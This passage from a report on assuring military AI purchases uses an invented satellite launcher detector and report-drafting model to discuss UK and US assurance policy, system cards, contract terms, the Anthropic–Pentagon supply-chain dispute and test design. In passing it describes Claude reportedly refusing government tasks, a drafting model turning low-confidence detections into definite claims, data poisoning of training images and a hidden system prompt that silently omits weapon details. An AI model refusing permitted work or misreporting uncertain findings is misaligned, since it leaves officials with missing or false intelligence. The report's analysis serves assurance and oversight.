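| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | What would defeat it |
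|---|---|---|
| Detection: analysts with the tool report at least 14 of 20 launchers and send no more than five false reports | A trial with serving analysts on images new to the vendor, with known ground truth | Some test images were in the training set, or every test launcher stood in the open |
| Even performance: no district or terrain type has more than twice the average rate of false marks | Results for each district, terrain type and season | Too few images of villages or snow to calculate a rate |
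| Privacy: the tool builds no record of a private person's movements | An inventory of stored data, and an attempt by testers to follow a vehicle | Testers reconstruct a farmer's month from the daily boxes around one tanker |
| Traceable sources: every statement links to an image, its date and the detector's score | A check of 200 random drafts against the images | A draft says "two launchers" on the strength of two very low scores |
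| Human review: analysts examine the image before approving a report and catch at least 90% of planted errors | Screen logs, and errors that testers plant during exercises | Analysts approve reports within seconds, or planted errors pass on night shifts |

The invented trial fails the first row because its ten false reports are twice the limit. The ministry can ask for a better detector, give analysts more time for each mark, or raise the limit, since it could reasonably have set a higher one for drone tasking at the start. If it raises the limit after seeing the result, it should record in the case what changed, why, and who approved it.

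The sub-claims also depend on one another. The figure of ten false reports holds only if analysts check carefully, because the detector alone produced 100. If the logs record analysts approving reports within seconds, the first claim fails along with the last one.

The privacy claim addresses the risk that the daily comparison will build a movement history for a water tanker that the tool repeatedly mistakes for a launcher. Testing whether the tool performs equally well across groups can also reduce privacy, a tension that the UK government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* describes for demographic data in general. To find out whether false marks fall mostly on one ethnic group, the tester needs a map of where that group lives, which could be dangerous to hold in a border region.

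The date belongs in the fourth claim because officials say old images contributed to the strike on the school in Minab. A reviewer should also look for hazards that the table leaves out. For example, the enemy might use decoys to send the drones to the wrong place, so the case would need a sixth claim about decoys or a plain statement that nobody has tested for them.

### How British project teams arrive at claims

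JSP 936 applies to software that detects objects for intelligence and surveillance, so it would cover the launcher tool. The UK Ministry of Defence requires an ethical risk assessment at the start of a project and whenever a material change affects the risk. Teams must also analyse the hazards the AI introduces, including failures in its data, and report any new hazards to the engineers responsible for the whole system's safety.

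The team rates each use by impact and likelihood, and the rating determines who must approve it. The organisation concerned approves minor and moderate risks. Major risks go to a defence-wide body, and severe or critical ones go to the ministry's second permanent secretary or, in exceptional cases, to ministers.

The rating is based on residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. This is a weakness for analytic tools, because their main safeguard is usually the person checking the output. Attentive review by analysts might reduce the launcher tool's risk from major to moderate, which would keep the decision within one organisation. If the analysts actually approve boxes in bulk, a relatively junior official will have accepted a major risk without knowing it. The team should therefore test whether analysts review the output as claimed before it settles the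 rating.

The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance on how to do the assessment isn't public, according to *Supporting Resources*, but other documents describe much of it. The ministry's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (September 2024) record a two-stage process. A team first does a quick assessment with a short questionnaire, sheets of questions on each principle and a library of earlier projects. If the risk is medium or higher, the team should then bring in experts and the people affected.

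The questionnaire's five questions appear in *The UK's AI Principles*, a set of discussion cards. They cover the system's purpose, the reasons for using AI, the people the system may affect, where it will be used, and how it could fail. For the launcher tool, the answer to the third question would include the farming villages. The fifth question also covers misuse, and an obvious example would be copying the boxes onto a target list.

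A team from King's College London won the contract for these cards from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the ministry's research arm. The cards are meant to start discussions among developers and don't produce pass marks. They include advice to reuse lessons from similar projects when a purchase is urgent, and a warning that "doing something stupid faster than your opponent is not a strategic advantage". Kainos, a company that worked with Dstl on the principles, reports that its workshops on ethics and harm typically informed the testing strategy. This is a supplier's account of its own work, but it shows how discussions about ethics can shape testing.

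The ministry's Defence AI Centre added an *AI Practitioner's Handbook* in 2026. According to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a law firm's summary, the handbook contains a map of recommended activities, the evidence for each, and the routes for escalating problems, along with checklists and templates, including one for a system card. The part on law, ethics and governance was still unfinished when Whittaker wrote.

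The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that JSP 936 is in many ways an "ideal end state". Its *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports that turning the policy into guidance for particular uses was still under way, and that every organisation identified the shortage of qualified people as the most significant challenge in its statement.

### The Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), recently renamed the Super Intelligence Office, built a toolkit for the same purpose. Teams work through six activities, known as SHIELD, from setting foundations to continuous monitoring. CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* explains that the assessment centres on Statements of Concern, which are short factual statements of risk. For example, a team might write, "The drafting model may report low-scoring boxes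 as definite launchers." It would then estimate the impact and likelihood, propose a mitigation, such as giving the drafting model the scores, and decide how to measure whether the mitigation worked. The toolkit also prompts teams to check that every requirement and concern has benchmarks for success and failure.

The process in CDAO's toolkit moves from hazard to threshold in much the same way, but it is voluntary. In 2026 CDAO still offered the toolkit, under the Department of War name, as a self-evaluation resource and described it as a "minimum viable product".

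Few people are available to help teams use it. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that GAO found the office had filled three of its ten responsible AI posts by February. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan remained incomplete. The working council on responsible AI didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. These shortfalls may help explain why requirements didn't match tenets in four of the ten surveyed projects.

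The department has also shifted its priorities towards speed. In its January strategy, the Department of War (2026) told staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It listed test and evaluation among the areas where "blockers" must be removed, and created a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. It also ordered the AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy. Programme managers can still use the toolkit, which is a sensible way to find hazards, but vendors can't assume that anyone will ask for the results.

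### Legal review of a tool that isn't a weapon

JSP 936 requires British projects to seek legal advice at the start and at relevant later stages, and suppliers need their own legal advice. The law applies to a tool's inputs as well as its use. *The UK's AI Principles* notes in its legal card that access to personal or sensitive information must be necessary, proportionate and authorised under the laws on investigatory powers. For a tool that searches intercepted messages, whether access meets these conditions may be the hardest legal question. Once people use the output to choose targets, the law of armed conflict applies to their decisions, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants.

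Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires states that have joined it to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". The launcher tool is not a weapon, but lawyers could argue that a targeting process built around it is a method of warfare. The argument seems weaker if the tool only directs drones. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024) from May record that panel members wanted future toolkits to give guidance on Article 36.

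US policy requires reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. A tool that only informs a targeting officer can fall outside these reviews, even if the officer nearly always accepts its advice. The scope of the reviews may also change. US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and in June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons.

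The assurance case can help here if it records which uses the legal adviser considered. For the launcher tool, it would record that the advice covers drone tasking. If a commander wants to put the boxes on a target list or connect them directly to a missile battery, the lawyers review the tool again first.

### Cases written to order

A vendor that wants a contract starts from the conclusion that its tool is safe, and may then choose hazards, thresholds and test images that support it. With a detector, the vendor can easily adjust the score threshold and rerun a test until it passes. Britain's armed forces had a similar problem with the Nimrod surveillance plane, one of which exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An independent review found in 2009 that the people who worked on the Nimrod's safety case had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway. Members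 of the ministry's ethics panel warned in May 2024 that risk assessments must not become a "tick-box exercise".

Defenders of assurance cases reply that outsiders can challenge the cases. The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 recommends an ethics manager and an independent assurance mechanism for projects with significant ethical risk, but doesn't require them. The responsible AI officers in the British defence organisations submit annual statements backed by evidence, but they don't test or certify systems. Most organisations reported seeking outside challenge in 2025. That helps only if the outsiders have the skill to notice a missing hazard and the access to test for it. The ministry's testers, using border images the vendor has never seen, can challenge the launcher tool more effectively than an ethics committee that reads the finished case.

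A second protection is to state the remaining risk openly. Kapusta and colleagues accept that no system is free of risk, and they count incomplete understanding of the system as one source of it. The UK Ministry of Defence uses the term "assurance risk" for uncertainty in the assurance process itself, and forbids using AI where this risk is too high. For the launcher tool, the statement might read, "Expect about ten false reports per 10,000 tiles. Performance in snow is unknown." A vendor might prefer to leave out the sentence about snow, so the ministry should write the statement.

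Such a statement is harder to ignore when it has a named owner. JSP 936 calls for a responsible person for each factor that contributes to the outcome, such as the correctness of the training data. When a tool moves from development to operations, the receiving organisation's responsible AI officer must understand and accept its risk. Representative Don Bacon told a 2025 hearing that the Pentagon often has "too little clarity in who is responsible for what", according to Military Times. On its own, naming an owner is the weakest of the three protections, because an owner under pressure to field the tool can approve almost any claim.

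### Questions without a threshold

Testing cannot settle some ethical questions, such as how many villagers a ministry may wrongly watch to find one launcher, or whether faster targeting is desirable at all. The ethics panel's members held that teams must find acceptable trade-offs in each case and can't reduce this to a checklist. They made an exception for some legal requirements, which teams may not trade away.

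An official benchmark for objectivity can hide disagreement about what the right answer is. In January the Department of War ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days. Mark Dalton of the free-market R Street Institute agreed in its *Tech leader* that military AI needs factual accuracy, but asked what objectivity means "when assessing adversary intentions or recommending targeting priorities". In October the Pentagon also wrote "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" into contract language. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that contractors will have 15 business days to answer a notice about an output that may break the rules. This procedure can settle a dispute about one answer. But two competent analysts can read the same troop movements and disagree about what the enemy intends, and a benchmark that marks one of them wrong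 would measure agreement with whoever wrote it.

An assurance case can still record how the ministry settled such a question. For the launcher tool, it would record which official chose the limit of twice the average rate of false marks, why, which alternatives the official rejected, and whether anyone consulted people who know the villages. Testers can then check whether the tool stays within the limit, but the case should present the limit's fairness to the villagers as the official's judgement.

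## What the vendor must document and disclose

An assurance case needs some evidence that testers can't produce and the vendor must supply. The ministry's testers can run the launcher detector on their own border images and count its mistakes, but they can't see how the vendor trained it, what went wrong for earlier customers, or what the vendor plans to change next month. The ministry has the most leverage to get this information before it signs the contract.

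### What testing won't reveal

Suppose the vendor bought a third of its launcher images from a broker, who had copied them from a website that anyone could edit. An enemy could have uploaded pictures of launchers under one pattern of camouflage net, all labelled as lorries, so that the detector learned to ignore whatever that net covers. A trial would expose this attack, known as data poisoning, only if the exercise team happened to use the same net, but a record of where the images came from would give the ministry a reason to check them.

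Labelling rules are just as hard to infer from outside. A trial may show that the detector marks water tankers as launchers without showing whether the labellers made the same mistake. If they did, more training on the same labels won't fix the error, and someone has to relabel the images.

Vendors also learn about failures that the next buyer never hears about. Officials at the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used a tool that assessed disaster damage from aerial images. They noticed that it struggled to distinguish types of dwelling, and expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but kept no record, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), and FEMA then kept the vendor on for another 12 months. FEMA has since retired the tool, but another agency that hires the same vendor would have to find these weaknesses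 again.

Language models usually run with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator doesn't see, and often with filters that block some kinds of output. For example, the drafting model's developer may have told it to avoid detailed descriptions of weapons. Most drafts about launchers would look normal, but now and then one would omit the missile type, and the headquarters would assume that nobody had identified it. A tester could read a thousand drafts without learning that the instruction existed.

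### A system card in six parts

Powell and Oswald (2024), in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, propose a system card template meant to bring out such facts. They wrote it for the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, after interviewing 28 people from government, industry and academia and holding a workshop with 11 industry representatives. Several interviewees were unhappy with existing cards, and one government official said people could "just write down an opinion" on them. The system card that OpenAI published for its GPT-4 model in 2023 is long and has no fixed structure, so readers can easily be persuaded by what it contains without noticing what it lacks.

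Their template therefore has six fixed parts, with an empty column for evidence beside every instruction. A version for the launcher tool would look roughly like this.

| Part | What it would record | Who would fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Version, components, named reviewers, areas of concern in red, amber or green, date of the next review | The ministry |
| Mission and legal compliance | Users, forbidden uses such as target lists, alternatives without AI, legal basis, licence | The ministry alone |
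| Supply chain | Who did each stage of the work, a contact at each firm, origin of the data, hardware, computing power and models | Ministry, vendor and model developer together |
| Performance and security | Test results with reasons for choosing each measure, attacks tried, remaining weaknesses | The vendor, then the ministry with its own tests |
| Ethical considerations | How the team dealt with fairness, transparency and accountability, empowerment, and privacy | The whole project team |
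| Iterative requirements | Analysts' training, error reports, monitoring, dates of updates and reviews | The ministry, with the vendor's update plans |

The summary is for senior officials, who are short of time. One told the researchers that they needed headline points and the assurance that trusted experts had looked closely. Anyone reusing a tool for a purpose its makers didn't intend must say so in the second part. This would apply if the launcher detector had begun as software for counting lorries in ports.

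Powell and Oswald want each supplier of sensitive systems to have at least one person with a security clearance, so that it and the agency can talk openly. They also suggest site visits, questionnaires on how a firm collected its data, and checks on whether its other customers raise security concerns. If a supplier won't give the information and the contract doesn't compel it, the agency fills in what it can and decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

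The performance part calls for results at several score thresholds, which prevents a vendor from presenting the best figures from different thresholds as one result. In the invented trial, the detector found 90% of the launchers, but only 15% of its marks were correct. With a higher threshold it might find 60%, with two-thirds of its marks correct. Quoting 90% and two-thirds together would overstate the detector's performance at both settings.

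The four headings in the ethics part come from GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, because the wider national security community hadn't agreed on a list of principles. A defence ministry could replace them with its own. The claims about villages and vehicle movements in the launcher tool's assurance case would go in the ethics part.

### Who checks the card, and what it can't do

The template separates the people who supply the evidence from those who assess it. Interviewees suggested a board with technical, legal and ethical expertise to advise one senior responsible officer. GCHQ already runs a system called Bailo, which stores model cards and requires technical and policy reviews of each.

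Powell and Oswald acknowledge several weaknesses. Experts who can review a card are scarce, and a board may be reluctant to take responsibility for a system that none of its members fully understands. Reviewers inside the agency may judge their own side's work too leniently. Assurance can turn into rubber-stamping, which gives officials false confidence. The paperwork also favours large companies over start-ups.

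The template itself also has gaps. Nobody had tried it on a real system when the researchers published it, and it isn't specific to language models or image detectors. They left it to later work to say which evidence is good enough. They also found that methods for showing an AI system is secure against attack needed much more research.

They treat the completed card as the assurance case. They considered a format that links each claim to its evidence by explicit argument, but found that it took a lot of work to write and made systems hard to compare. The drawback of the card is that it can contain plenty of evidence but no explanation of why that evidence is sufficient. For the launcher tool, it would be safer to keep the table of claims as well and use the card to supply the evidence for each row.

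### Contract terms that make the evidence obtainable

If a vendor leaves part of a card blank, the ministry needs a contractual right to demand the missing information. "Contract is king," a law enforcement lawyer told Powell and Oswald, who list terms that would create such a right. Some of these terms let the buyer audit the supplier, make spot checks or send an independent auditor. If the supplier is worried about its trade secrets, a trusted third party can hold the material in escrow, where the auditor can examine it under agreed conditions.

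The buyer also needs rights to data. GAO reports that FEMA couldn't share its damage tool's results with state governments because it hadn't obtained those rights when it signed the contract. For the launcher tool, the ministry would want to own its analysts' corrections, which show where the detector fails, and to decide whether the vendor may use them to improve products for other customers. Rights to the model itself are harder to get, and the vendor of the drafting model may not hold them.

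A simple clause might require the vendor to announce any new version 30 days ahead, describe what changed and keep the old version available until the ministry accepts the new one. Without such a clause, the two sides may argue over whether retraining is a change to the contract or ordinary maintenance. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence In Defense Contracting* lists this among the questions contracting officers now ask.

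The vendor's duty to report and repair faults should cover faults that other customers find, because the ministry can't discover those itself. Powell and Oswald would also require saving a dated copy of the system when harm occurs. If a false report led to a strike, investigators could rerun the same detector on the same image tile.

A ministry can enforce the contract's terms by withholding payment, demanding a repair or ending the contract. In the United States, a vendor that lies also risks prosecution or a civil claim under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. According to Mondaq, risky practices include overstating a model's accuracy, hiding known limitations and billing for the development of a "proprietary" model that is really licensed. The act does little about a limitation the vendor never looked for, so the contract has to specify which tests the vendor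 must run.

Buyers can adapt published clauses for these requirements. The City of Amsterdam has published draft clauses on disclosing technical details, design choices and the reasons for individual decisions, and the European Commission has published model clauses for buying AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026), the American defence authorisation act for 2026 directs the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys, covering risks such as data poisoning, and to include it in contractors' obligations.

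Standard clauses help less when a department avoids standard contracts. In its October 2026 guide, the Pentagon favours "other transactions", flexible agreements outside the normal procurement rules, wherever the law allows them (The Legal 500, *DoW Issues New Online Guide To Prototype Other Transactions*, 2026). In July 2025 it made such agreements, each worth up to $200 million, with four leading AI companies. These agreements attract firms that dislike government paperwork, but the buyer must itself negotiate each right to evidence.

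### What GAO found in 13 purchases

GAO's auditors examined 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies and read 44 contracts and agreements the agencies signed between 2018 and early 2025. Four of the 13 were Department of Defense purchases, including Maven and the Army's Project Linchpin, which builds shared infrastructure and testing services for AI. GAO chose the cases for variety, so they don't show how common a problem is across government.

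To get new capabilities quickly, the department funded Maven's early contracts without well-defined requirements, so officials later found that they couldn't hold vendors to their weekly deliveries. They are now writing performance measures into follow-on contracts. They also held a two-day meeting of lawyers, programme staff and contracting officers on rights to data and models, and still wanted more training afterwards. They gave several companies small contracts and tested their products before committing to larger ones, an approach that would suit a ministry buying the launcher tool.

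For a FEMA planning tool, by contrast, officials used an existing contract to meet a deadline. The contract's terms didn't let them require the vendor to test the tool after the award.

Officials at all the agencies GAO interviewed reported a shortage of technical experts and difficulty in choosing tests. None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its purchases, because their policies didn't require it. GAO recommended that each start doing so, including lessons about contract clauses, and all four agreed. That seems a modest remedy when agencies lack both rights and experts, but it would take little effort and would have preserved the FEMA officials' observation about dwellings.

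### The Pentagon's October 2026 templates

The Pentagon has since given its buyers three templates, issued with a memo of 20 October 2026 from John Tenaglia, who directs its contracting policy (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The office that needs the tool uses the first to choose which disclosures to demand. The second lists the documents bidders must submit, and the third supplies language for the contract.

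The templates carry out a presidential order against "woke AI" and a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Under the memo, an agency buying a language model must request at least four things: the acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. The agency may also ask about system prompts, content filters, attempts to provoke biased output, training done abroad, and changes made to satisfy foreign regulators. It may also request test scores and details of any controls a reseller has added.

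This would be useful for the launcher tool's drafting model, because the ministry could learn of an instruction that suppresses weapon details. The principle of "truth-seeking" also includes admitting uncertainty when information is incomplete, so a draft that turns two doubtful boxes into "two launchers" would violate it. MeriTalk reports that the templates also extend to subcontractors and make compliance a material term, which gives the department contractual grounds to act if a vendor refuses to correct a fault.

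Contractors get 15 business days to answer a notice. That may suit a dispute about a biased summary, but it is slow for an intelligence tool in wartime. Three weeks is more than half of the 38 days over which the Pentagon counted its strikes on Iran. A ministry would need a separate clause for urgent faults, with a deadline measured in hours.

The templates' larger limitation is that they address truthfulness and neutrality in language models, so a vendor could satisfy them without disclosing how often its detector mistakes a tanker for a launcher. OMB only tells agencies to consider similar terms for other kinds of AI. Its list of disclosures omits labelling rules, failures at other customers and the accuracy of the whole system in its intended use. OMB mentions planned updates only in a footnote, which advises agencies to consider asking for new disclosures when a vendor adds features.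 It also discourages agencies from demanding model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model.

The rules may not apply to military intelligence at all, because OMB exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles there where practicable. The Vanguard USA notes that Harper's report doesn't cover how the Pentagon's guidance treats these systems. Parts of the department can also adapt the wording to each purchase. That flexibility is sensible, but Lyskawa (2026) warns in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* that officials could apply the guidance's broad language unevenly and deter smaller vendors.

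### When the vendor doesn't know

The launcher vendor may not know which intelligence documents the drafting model was trained on, because another firm built the model. OMB accepts that whether the ministry gets an answer then depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

Under the British policy JSP 936, AI that the Ministry of Defence buys must meet the same standard as AI it builds. If a vendor can't answer a question about its tool, the ministry must find the answer elsewhere, restrict the tool's use or go without it.

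The ministry could ask the developer directly, under a confidentiality agreement and through a cleared contact. It could also require the vendor to include the ministry's rights in its contract with the developer, although a small vendor has little bargaining power over a large developer. Or it could use a model whose weights anyone can download. The ministry could then keep a fixed copy that no outsider can update, but there may be nobody to ask about the training data. According to Powell and Oswald, an agency without a relationship with the supplier has to gather all the evidence itself.

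If none of this works, the ministry could limit the damage by restricting the drafting model to filling in a set form from the detector's boxes, scores and dates, and having ordinary software check that every number in the paragraph matches the database. The unanswered question about training data would then matter much less.

All these options require skill from the buyer. One industry interviewee told Powell and Oswald that ignorance in the defence and security sector was the "single biggest limiting factor" in buying effective systems. Powell and Oswald recommend borrowing specialists from other government bodies, training the people who review cards and use the tools, building a library of approved test methods, and publishing worked examples of completed cards. They also want government lawyers to draft standard clauses. The worked examples look the most worthwhile, because they would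 show a vendor that has never sold to an intelligence agency what a sufficient answer looks like.

A ministry can also pay outsiders to assess a tool. The UK government has promoted a market in AI assurance, and its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation compiled a portfolio of techniques that includes bias audits, performance tests and certification by independent bodies. Powell and Oswald found that this general market neglected protection against deliberate attack. Many of the relevant standards were still drafts in 2023, and suppliers had their own schemes, such as Palantir's "AI on RAILS", so their evidence is hard to compare. Outside auditors are most useful for narrow factual checks, such as whether the images in the training set match the vendor's list. Few auditors know enough about the mission to judge whether the launcher tool suits a border headquarters.

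### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The acceptable use policy, the first document on OMB's list, lists the uses of a model that its developer prohibits. In 2026 a disagreement over such limits led to a court case between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

The department began using Claude in 2024, according to the court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on the later appeals opinion, reports that Anthropic relaxed its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts include the words "any lawful use". The department held that vendors should impose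 no limits beyond those in statute, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026).

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and it refused on the 26th. On the 27th he announced that the company was a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He made a formal determination on 3 March, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

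The Pentagon's first argument is that no company should "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed", as under secretary Emil Michael put it in iTnews' *AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says*. Michael had found AI contracts that barred planning an operation if it might lead to explosions, and he feared that a model could stop working mid-operation if an operator broke the terms. He didn't name the company, but Anthropic's Claude was then the only model on the department's classified systems. In November he said that Anthropic's terms excluded battlefield management and weapons development, but neither matches the two prohibitions described in the opinion.

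The second argument is about control after delivery. The government called Claude "subject to manipulation" by its maker, Anthropic, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The government dropped the claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version once it was in place, but still argued that the company could influence the model's behaviour.

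Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that Anthropic wanted assurances about the two uses and the government refused any restrictions. Anthropic's lawyer argued that a department dissatisfied with a model can simply not buy it, without damaging the maker's reputation, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The company also says the government punished it for its public views and denied it the notice and chance to reply that the law requires.

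Two courts ruled on two separate designations under different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco, found for Anthropic. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) says that the government had banned defence contractors from any business with the company, even unrelated to the military, and that the record justifying this was "slim". Lin held that the designation violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

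On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a national security risk. It noted that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates, and it cited cases of Claude reportedly refusing government tasks, though Anthropic had since resolved them. Any developer trains its own model and most can offer updates, so the first part of this reasoning could apply to many other developers. The refusals and the dispute over terms are more specific to this case.

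If the launcher tool runs on the ministry's computers and only the ministry's staff can install a new version, the vendor can't alter it during an operation, whatever the vendor's policy is. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 calls for contract clauses to that effect, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The tool may still refuse some requests because of how the developer trained it, so the vendor should list known refusals on the system card and the ministry should test for more.

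Limits on use are a matter for negotiation. A ministry has good reason to reject terms that leave a commander unsure what is allowed, and a developer can reasonably refuse to sell a model for uses it won't support. OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon hours after Hegseth's announcement of 27 February, and its chief executive suggested that the deal contained similar restrictions, which implies that agreement was possible. Removing the limits also has a drawback. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a comment on the Pentagon's January strategy, argues that "any lawful use" terms shift risk management to the government. The buyer then has to work out for itself which lawful uses the model is bad at.

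On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted a rehearing because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

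The designation still stood at that point. The Pentagon kept using Claude in the Iran campaign after the talks collapsed, but Michael said on 20 November that it no longer did so for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The designation also affects contractors that built on Claude. An American vendor whose report-drafting tool depended on it would have to find another model, obtain new disclosures from that model's developer, and show again that the tool's drafts are sound.

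## Testing the model before operators use it

Testers can learn from a system card where a detector is likely to fail, but they have to run the detector to learn how often it does. The ministry's testers therefore try the launcher tool in a laboratory before any analyst relies on it, using images they chose and labelled themselves. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is a manual for government teams that do this work, and includes a section on the test frameworks that the Pentagon's AI office issued in 2024.

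The Department of Defense accepts that testers can no longer cover everything an AI component might do. An aircraft's behaviour changes smoothly except in conditions that engineers know in advance, such as close to the speed of sound, so a test pilot can measure a few speeds and infer the rest. An AI detector, however, might find a launcher when the sun is at 40 degrees, miss it at 41 and find it again at 42, and no theory predicts where such gaps will be. The department therefore wants testers to measure average performance with a fixed test on a planned set of images, and to measure worst-case performance separately by deliberately searching for failures.

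### Building the test set

The testers start from the concept of employment. If the headquarters will use the tool every morning to direct drones, the test has to cover the border region's terrain, weather, satellites and types of launcher. Four kinds of terrain, three of weather, two satellites and three launcher types already make 72 combinations. Nobody has enough launcher images for all of them, so the testers pick the combinations that occur most often or where a mistake would do the most harm, and list the rest as untested. They also record the detector's version and fix its score threshold, so that nobody can adjust the threshold after seeing the images.

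Next they need images that the detector has never processed. A vendor usually trains the model on one part of its own data and keeps the rest for a final test. During training it may also split the first part into, say, five pieces, train on four, check on the fifth, and rotate until each piece has served as the check. These are good practices, but the final test images still come from the same places and the same labellers as the training images. Engineers can also spoil the test by accident. If they assign image tiles at random, half of a depot can end up in the training set and the other half in the test set. Splitting the images by place and date prevents this. The Department of Defense recommends that government testers take part in dividing the data, and expects them to insist on approving the contents of any independent test.

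Testers need a large sample of ordinary image tiles from the border to measure false alarms. Because 10,000 of these tiles might contain only ten launchers, testers also need a second set with many launchers, taken from exercises and older operations, to measure what share of launchers the detector finds.

When testers have too few real images, as they may for launchers in snow, they can generate artificial ones. But the detector may rely on some detail that the artificial images lack or exaggerate. The Department of Defense suggests comparing the two sets with principal components analysis, which finds the main ways in which the items in a data set differ from one another. If the real images vary in quite different ways from the artificial ones, the artificial ones are flawed. A match is only weak evidence that the artificial images are realistic enough, because nobody knows beforehand which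 details matter to the detector, so testers should report the results on artificial images separately.

After the test, the department should give the vendor a summary of results by condition but withhold the image tiles. An engineer who knows which 12 launchers the detector missed can train it on those 12, and the next test on the same images will then measure memorisation instead of the ability to find new launchers.

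### Deciding what each image contains

Testers know what was present in an exercise, but expert analysts have to decide what images of the real border show. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the director of NGA, the Pentagon's agency for imagery and maps, called telling combatants from non-combatants one of the hardest things in targeting, according to Breaking Defense's *NGA slates $700M for AI data labeling; launches standard model push* (2024). Labelling is also slow, because people must mark each object in a precise form that the software can use and others must check it. NGA planned to spend more than $700 million on labels, mainly to train models. A test set is much smaller but needs more accurate labels, because one error among 100 test launchers changes the result by a percentage point, while one among a million training labels hardly matters.

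A sensible procedure is for two analysts to label every tile without seeing each other's work or the detector's output, and for a third, more senior analyst to settle the disagreements. Suppose each of the first two marks 100 of 100,000 tiles as containing launchers, and 80 tiles appear on both lists. They disagree about 40 of the 120 tiles that at least one of them marked, even though they agree on 99.96% of all tiles. If experts dispute a third of the likely launchers, nobody can show that a detector finds 95% of them. Tiles that the third analyst can't settle belong in a separate category.

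The detector may also find launchers that every analyst missed, and the first scoring will count these as false alarms. Testers can send the alerts back for a second look, but they should mix in tiles the detector didn't flag, so that the analysts can't tell which ones it did. Otherwise some analysts will be swayed by the detector's choices.

### Recall, precision and the false-alarm rate

A detector can mark a tile that contains a launcher (a true positive), mark an empty tile (a false positive), pass over an empty tile (a true negative) or miss a launcher (a false negative). Testers combine the counts into three measures:

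- Recall is the share of real launchers that the detector finds: true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives).
- The false-alarm rate is the share of empty tiles that it wrongly marks: false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives).
- Precision is the share of its alerts that are right: true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives).

"False-alarm rate" can mean the share of alerts that are wrong, or the number of false alarms per hour or per square kilometre, so a contract should spell out the formula. It should also state what counts as a hit. A detection box that covers half a launcher may be accurate enough for sending a drone but not for aiming a weapon.

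The launcher tool's morning delivery might be 100,000 tiles, of which 100 contain launchers. With 90% recall, the detector finds 90 of them. With a 1% false-alarm rate, it also marks 999 of the 99,900 empty tiles. The analysts receive 1,089 alerts, and 90 of them, about 8%, are right. Both figures in the vendor's brochure were true, and still 11 out of 12 alerts are wrong, because empty tiles outnumber launchers by almost a thousand to one. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. In general,

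precision = r × p ÷ (r × p + f × (1 − p)),

where r is recall, f is the false-alarm rate and p is the share of tiles that contain a launcher.

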